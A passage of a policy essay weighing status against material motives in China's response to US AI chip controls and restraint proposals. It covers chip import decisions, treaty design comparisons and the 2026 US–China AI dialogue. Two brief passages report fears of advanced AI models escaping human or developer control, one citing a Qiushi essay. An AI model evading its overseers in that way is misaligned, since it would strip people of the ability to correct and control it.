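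Fear of sabotage would also lead to such a rule. Disabling the chips used to train a model would delay the model, but disabling the chips that run a finished model could cut off millions of users at once. A cautious security planner would therefore keep foreign chips out of inference even if China had no chip industry to protect.

A further condition helps to separate status grievance from economic and security interest. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 H200s, and that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. If Beijing set that condition, avoiding dependence was not its main aim, because Washington can cut off a Chinese company's chips more easily in Malaysia than in Guizhou. Keeping the chips abroad does leave the home market to Chinese suppliers, and it would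 also fit a narrower fear of suspect hardware inside China's own networks. Status grievance explains the condition poorly, because buying from the Americans is no less demeaning when the chips go to Malaysia.

The table shows how well each explanation fits the main steps. None of its judgements is certain, and several depend on unnamed sources.

| Step | Offence | Protection of chipmakers | Fear of dependence or sabotage |
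|---|---|---|---|
| Summons over backdoors | Possible, as a pretext | Possible, as a pretext | Fits well |
| Pressure not to buy the H20 | Fits well | Fits well | Fits well |
| Seven months without H200 approvals | Fits only if the new terms also offended, or the anger lasted | Fits well | Fits well, if the fear was about software or sabotage |
| Approval for training, with inference steered to Chinese chips | Does not explain the difference | Fits well | Fits well |
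| Most H200s kept abroad | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits sabotage, but not dependence |

### What the companies wanted

Chinese companies did not appear to share their leaders' reported anger, or at least did not let it affect their purchases. AsiaOne's sources said small quantities of chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. At the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

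A company that bought one of these servers paid about 4 million yuan more than it would have a year earlier, and the government could have lowered the price by letting in more chips from Hong Kong. The increase gives some idea of the cost of Beijing's import restrictions, but it can't be used to infer the motive, because restrictions raise prices whatever the reason for them, and demand for AI was also growing.

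These costs are weaker evidence of how much the leadership cares than they would be if the money came from its own budget. Companies pay the extra 4 million yuan for a server, while an official in the planning ministry pays nothing and may be glad that the price gives companies a reason to try Huawei.

The size of the Hong Kong stockpile, which seems to be the most striking evidence of Beijing's resistance, is uncertain. The estimate of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people. Nvidia said it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, and Kessler had called earlier shipments trivial. The estimate therefore seems too high, unless Nvidia sent several hundred thousand chips to Hong Kong without yet counting them as sales. Even a much smaller stockpile would show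 that Beijing was holding back chips its companies wanted.

On 17 November, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Beijing may therefore not be the only reason China received no new H200s after that date.

The Chinese government also has several agencies with different jobs. Engadget, following the *Financial Times*, reports that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop new H20 orders until its security review was over or face substantial fines. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips at all. One would expect such a broad request from planners who wanted a Chinese chip industry. Lutnick's remark may have angered the leaders above both agencies, but each agency also had its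 own reasons to act.

### Millions of orders for a weaker card

In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts the price at about $11,400 per card and total Chinese orders at more than 6 million. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers. It is weaker than the H200, but American rules allow Chinese companies to buy it.

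The companies probably ordered more cards than they need, because buyers who expect a supplier to ration a product have good reason to ask for far too much of it. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5–10% of what they had requested. By November Radar Digital's *Nvidia* put expected deliveries at tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, or about 1% of the total. Still, the companies evidently wanted many cards that were well below Nvidia's best.

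Beijing seems to have been friendlier to the RTX Pro 5500 than to the H200, the opposite of what we would expect if the insult lay in receiving inferior chips. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relays a report by The Information that China's industry ministry had asked companies for their purchase plans and told some of them that the government intended to approve those plans. That report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

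No one seems to have publicly confirmed since then that Beijing has approved the large orders. Two later reports make approval more plausible. The production limits that Radar Digital describes are Nvidia's, so its account does not depend on Beijing blocking the cards. And Weimob, a Chinese online shopping and marketing services company, plans to buy about 5,000 of the cards and lease out some of the computing power, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). A company would be unlikely to let such a plan become public if it expected the government to forbid it. But companies' plans and orders do not prove that the government has approved the purchases.

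Approval would also seem to conflict with the protection explanation, because cheap cards in large numbers could take more business from Chinese chipmakers than a few H200s reserved for training. The most likely explanation is that computing power had become so scarce that Chinese chipmakers could sell everything they made anyway, so tens of thousands of imported cards would take very little business from them.

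In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another of Nvidia's weaker cards. Regulators had reportedly concluded that Chinese processors were as good as the Nvidia products that Washington allowed. A year later, the industry ministry was apparently ready to allow in a similar card. Washington was still withholding its best chips, but Chinese companies were much shorter of computing power. If that shortage changed Beijing's mind, its objection in 2025 was probably about material interests rather than status.

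A narrower version of the status explanation could account for both decisions. Nvidia made the RTX Pro 6000D specially for China, whereas the RTX Pro 5500 seems to be an ordinary product that Chinese companies can buy without special permission from Washington. A government might accept a weak chip but resent one that a rival had weakened specifically for it. Washington could test this by letting Nvidia sell China the H200 without individual licences or a payment to the US government, while keeping the quantity and customer price the same. If Beijing then released the chips in Hong Kong, that would show that it cared more about how Washington treated China than about the chips themselves.

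### Whether the insult changed the timing

Beijing may have already decided to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, and Lutnick's remarks may have made it act sooner or more harshly. Tom's Hardware describes an existing effort that "intensified" after the interview. TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chips quicker than expected* gives a similar account.

China's policy of discouraging H20 purchases began before the insult. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In March 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the planning commission's energy-efficiency rules could keep it out of new data centres. Tom's Hardware also mentions a requirement that data centres buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese manufacturers.

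Companies kept buying large numbers of H20s until Washington blocked the sales in April 2025, so the early guidance cannot have been very strict. By August, companies that ignored the regulators risked fines. Lutnick's interview is one possible reason for the change. Another is the April ban, which had just shown that Washington could stop the supply at any time. Chinese chips were also improving, and the Chip Security Act had given regulators a new reason to worry about tracking.

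Internal documents would best separate these causes. If a draft from early July 2025 already contained the instructions that companies received in August, the insult made little difference. If the draft had milder terms or a later start date, and officials changed it in the two weeks after the interview without mentioning a new security or industrial reason, offence would be the better explanation. Minutes in which officials discussed the remarks would also help, though they might show only that someone found the remarks useful in arguing for the instructions.

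Without such documents, an observer could compare the H20 with the MI308, a similar chip from the American company AMD. Washington had blocked both in April and agreed to release both in July, but Lutnick's interview was mainly about Nvidia. If Chinese regulators became much stricter about the H20 but not the MI308, the insult might be the reason. The backdoor allegations about Nvidia, or its far larger number of Chinese customers, could also explain the difference.

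Later events also offer a little evidence that the restrictions were driven more by industrial policy than by anger over the television interview. Anger should fade, while an industrial policy should last until the industry can manage without it. The restrictions spread in the months after the interview, reaching the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The government relaxed its position on the H200 the following July, when AI developers badly needed more computing power. This evidence is limited because officials can keep enforcing a rule long after the anger that prompted it has faded.

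In late August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2–5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if the political obstacles disappeared. If offence led Beijing to impose its restrictions three months earlier than it otherwise would have, Chinese companies may have missed out on about that much in chips. More tact from the commerce secretary might have allowed those sales, but it probably would not have persuaded Beijing to keep its market open to Nvidia.

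## Objections to restraint proposals and the US–China talks of 2026

The United States could impose chip controls without China's consent, but a restraint proposal requires it. A refusal is therefore more informative than a protest, because a government gives up little by protesting a control but loses the benefits of any agreement it rejects. A refusal may also be a bargaining tactic, since the other side can return with better terms.

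A country that is behind also has a particular reason to fear restraint. Under chip controls it can still try to catch up by making its own chips or writing better software, but signing an agreement to stop where it is would mean promising not to try.

### Four designs for an agreement

How much a follower would lose under an agreement depends on the agreement's design. Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power for AI and the follower has 40. Without an agreement, both expect the leader to have 300 units in five years and the follower 180, so the follower would rise from 40% of the leader's computing power to 60%. The table compares four agreements with invented limits.

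| Design | Leader after five years | Follower after five years | Growth the follower gives up | Follower's strength relative to the leader | Follower's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps of 150 | 150 | 150 | 30 | 100% | Equal |
| Freeze at current levels | 100 | 40 | 140 | 40% | One rule for both, but the present order becomes permanent |
| Fixed ratio of 10:6 | 250 | 150 | 30 | 60% | Inferior, in writing |
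| Equal procedures, no caps | 300 | 180 | 0 | 60% | Equal |

Equal caps on computing power favor the country that is behind, because it gives up little growth and catches up. The leader gives up its lead and half the computing power it expected to have. Under equal procedures, both countries might test their models before release and warn each other of accidents. Neither would lose computing power, though inspectors could learn secrets.

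How much a freeze would hurt the follower depends on what it expects to happen without one. If chip controls would hold the follower to 75 units in five years, only 25% of the leader's strength, a freeze at 40% would improve its relative position. A government that says a freeze would lock in its rival's lead therefore implies that it expects to catch up without one.

### Which comparisons would separate the motives

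A follower would get 150 units of computing power under both equal caps of 150 and the 10:6 ratio, but the ratio would give the leader 250. If the follower strongly prefers equal caps, it must care about its position relative to the leader and not only about its own computing power. That position could matter for security, market share or rank. Disputes over naval ratios between the world wars were ambiguous in the same way, because a smaller fleet was both weaker and lower in rank.

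A negotiator could isolate status by comparing the freeze with a treaty that set the same numbers, 100 and 40, as a permitted ratio of 10:4. Each country would have the same number of computers under either arrangement. Under the freeze, everyone has to stop, while the ratio assigns one country a smaller entitlement. If the follower would sign the freeze but not the ratio, it objects to the form of the limit rather than to the number of computers it would have.

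The negotiator could also measure the strength of that objection. If the follower would accept the written ratio once its share rose from 40 to 45, avoiding the inferior entitlement is worth about five units to it. For this comparison, both treaties would need the same inspectors and expiry date. The follower might still fear that a written ratio would set a precedent for later treaties, which would be a concern about instrumental status.

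No government has offered China such a choice, but other governments have made a few gestures of recognition that brought it little or no relief from chip controls.

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who told the meeting that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

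The invitation treated China as only a partial member of the group that discusses AI safety. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, publicly urged the British government to withdraw the invitation. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed on testing new models.

Washington tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit. The next day, Beijing published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "exclusive groups" and attempts to hold back other countries' AI. In December, China's commerce ministry was still complaining about the controls as usual. The continued complaints are only slight evidence against a status motive, because Britain could not grant American recognition, and a seat among 28 countries would not satisfy a government that wanted equal rank with the United States.

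### Trump's "G2"

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump offered China something closer to that rank by posting that "the G2" would be convening. The name implies a group of two leading powers, by analogy with the G7 and G20. Using it requires no material concession, and it excludes every other country, including America's allies.

The meeting also produced that autumn's trade deal, in which both governments suspended export restrictions, so China's later behaviour cannot show what the phrase achieved. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers. Washington postponed new trade actions over China's shipbuilding and logistics industries until late 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Those terms would have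 pleased even a government that put no weight on status.

China may not want the G2 title. In 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao told President Obama that China disagreed with the idea of a G2. A country that presents itself as the champion of developing countries can lose influence among them by joining a club of two. China's concern could be material, since it wants their votes and markets, or it could be about its rank among them.

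### One agreement with two names

The agreement of September 2026 came closest to an equal-status offer on AI. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xi made a state visit to Washington that month, and Trump greeted him at the airbase. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes Trump's "unusual warmth" towards Xi and a summit without major breakthroughs.

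They published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

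The choice between "AI" and "SI" is more interesting than the order of the countries, which means nothing because by diplomatic custom each government puts itself first in its own copy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's English announcement of the agreement, uses "artificial intelligence" instead, as did China's foreign ministry spokesperson two days later.

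China would have lost nothing material by using Trump's word, "superintelligence", and might have pleased him. Beijing may not have wanted to take its vocabulary from Washington. It may also have had a practical reason, since researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and the American name could have narrowed the subject or confused Chinese readers. Both governments went ahead under their own names, and neither seems to have made an issue of it.

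The agreement would change little in either country's AI industry. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that it includes no commitment to slow development. In the table of designs, it is an early form of equal procedures with no caps. It has some security value, since China would want to hear quickly if an American model escaped its developer's control. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

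We can therefore infer almost nothing about China's motives from its acceptance, because a government that cared about rank would welcome a dialogue between equals and one that cared only about security would welcome warnings that required nothing in return. Remarks by Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, on 28 September supported both readings. He said that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, which fits poorly with the idea that China mainly wants to be one of two leading powers.

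### What happened at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave nine days before the meeting, in which he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

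In public, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This goes beyond Xi's 2024 understanding with President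 Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it still limits how armies use AI and not how capable the systems may become.

The promised second round of the dialogue is harder to trace. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it in the Chinese magazine Caixin as due that month. He thought the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. An agreement on such requirements would come closer to restraint than anything the two governments have announced.

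### Whether China tied safety to chips

If China had refused to discuss AI safety until Washington relaxed its chip controls, that would be good evidence of a material interest. The first exchange on AI took place in September within the two countries' trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so the same officials could easily have made progress on one subject conditional on the other. Looser chip controls were also among Xi's main requests that week, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

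China nevertheless agreed to the dialogue although Washington announced no relief. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims for the November round:

1. The two sides should agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
2. They should settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to do so.
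3. China should take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries should be heard.

The list does not include chips. The demand for full participation comes closest to a claim about status, but it could also serve an economic interest, since a country that helps write the rules can shape them to favor its companies.

Beijing sometimes makes safety talks conditional. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 it had a new grievance about chips, because the remote-access rule appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still received Trump and asked for coordination on AI.

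We can't conclude that China regards the two subjects as separate. The AI dialogue requires so little of either government that boycotting it would put little pressure on Washington, and Beijing may have hoped that good relations would bring relief later. A proposal for real caps would give Beijing much more to bargain with. If it then asked for chips in return, that would point to material interest. If it asked instead to be removed from the arms-embargo list that the November rule uses to define restricted customers, even though the same chips would still need a licence, status would be the better explanation.

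### Whether equal treatment softened the protests

Chinese officials kept complaining about the controls after the state visit, although an observer looking for a status grievance would expect them to complain less. Mao Ning objected to discriminatory lists on 12 November. On 16 November, she was asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. China News Service reported her as saying that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles.

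That sounds like a complaint about membership, though Beijing had used almost the same words in its initiative of October 2023. Chinese companies could also lose business because of a supply-chain agreement. Her answer shows that the complaint about exclusion continued after the September agreement, but not whether exclusion itself or its material effects mattered more.

The protest of 17 November against the remote-access rule is a poor test for another reason. Washington had just taken away computing power that Chinese companies were using, so material losses rose while recognition was unusually high. An unchanged level of protest could mean that recognition had no effect, or that it offset some of the anger over the new losses. In the earlier hypothetical example, recognition without access lowered China's objection only from 80 to 70, and nobody could detect such a small change in the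 ministries' stock phrases.

The September agreement may have given China's officials a new argument. They accused Washington of departing from the understandings the two leaders had reached, a charge they could not have made without those understandings. A gesture of equality can lead a government to judge its later treatment by a higher standard.

### Fear of an American lead and fear of losing control

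The main Chinese argument against restraint is that it would make an American lead permanent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI, which he said would require cooperation with China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused him of spreading fear to give the United States an advantage. He had given them some grounds for suspicion by also arguing that China should be prevented from becoming the dominant AI power.

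This argument is largely about material interest. A country that stops while it is behind gives up income and military strength that its rival already has, so the objection should weaken if that country gets a higher cap or guaranteed use of its rival's systems. Other governments share the worry. Pakistan warned at the UN Security Council that month that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

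Chinese officials also have reasons to want restraint. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. If that is right, a trailing country is in as much danger as the leader and could gain security from an agreement that leaves it behind.

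A government can accept both arguments, in which case its decision depends on how it weighs them. Suppose it values the growth it would lose under a freeze at 100 units and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 2,000. If the freeze lowered the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, the added safety would be worth 60 units, so the government should refuse. A reduction of eight percentage points would be worth 160 units, so it should accept, even though its rival would stay ahead.

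The essay is therefore evidence that Beijing may come to value restraint more highly, but not that it would accept an inferior position in exchange. The essay may also support China's claim to a larger role in governing AI, since a government that warns of a danger to everyone can ask to help manage it. If Chinese leaders became convinced of the danger and still rejected a freeze they thought would prevent it, their objection would more plausibly be about China's rank than it is now, and less plausibly about lost growth.

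### American refusals

The United States may also be protecting its rank as the leading country. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". After the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. "Leadership" can mean being first for its own sake, or having the profits and weapons that come with it.

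He also mirrored Beijing's accusation, calling the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Each government thus suspected that restraint would favour the other. They cannot both be right about the same agreement, but each may gain at home by making the claim.

The arrangements the United States has accepted give some evidence of its motives. Its officials have been willing to treat China as an equal in ceremony and procedure. Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. An administration that objected to equal rank with China would probably have avoided a joint dialogue and would not have spoken of a G2. The Trump administration may still object to having one vote among nearly two hundred at the United Nations, either because that would lower its standing or because it could not control the result.

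Bessent gave a security reason for staying ahead. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said American companies needed to maintain their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If that is the main concern, a verified end to the attacks should make Washington more willing to accept limits. He also said the proper chip restrictions would be in place, so the administration was not offering to trade them for China's cooperation on safety.

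Equal caps would end both the United States' lead and its higher rank, so an American refusal could reflect either status grievance or economic and security interest. A freeze would preserve both the lead and the rank. If Washington also rejected a freeze that it could verify, it would have to have a reason other than protecting them, such as the growth it would forgo or a belief that it could pull further ahead.
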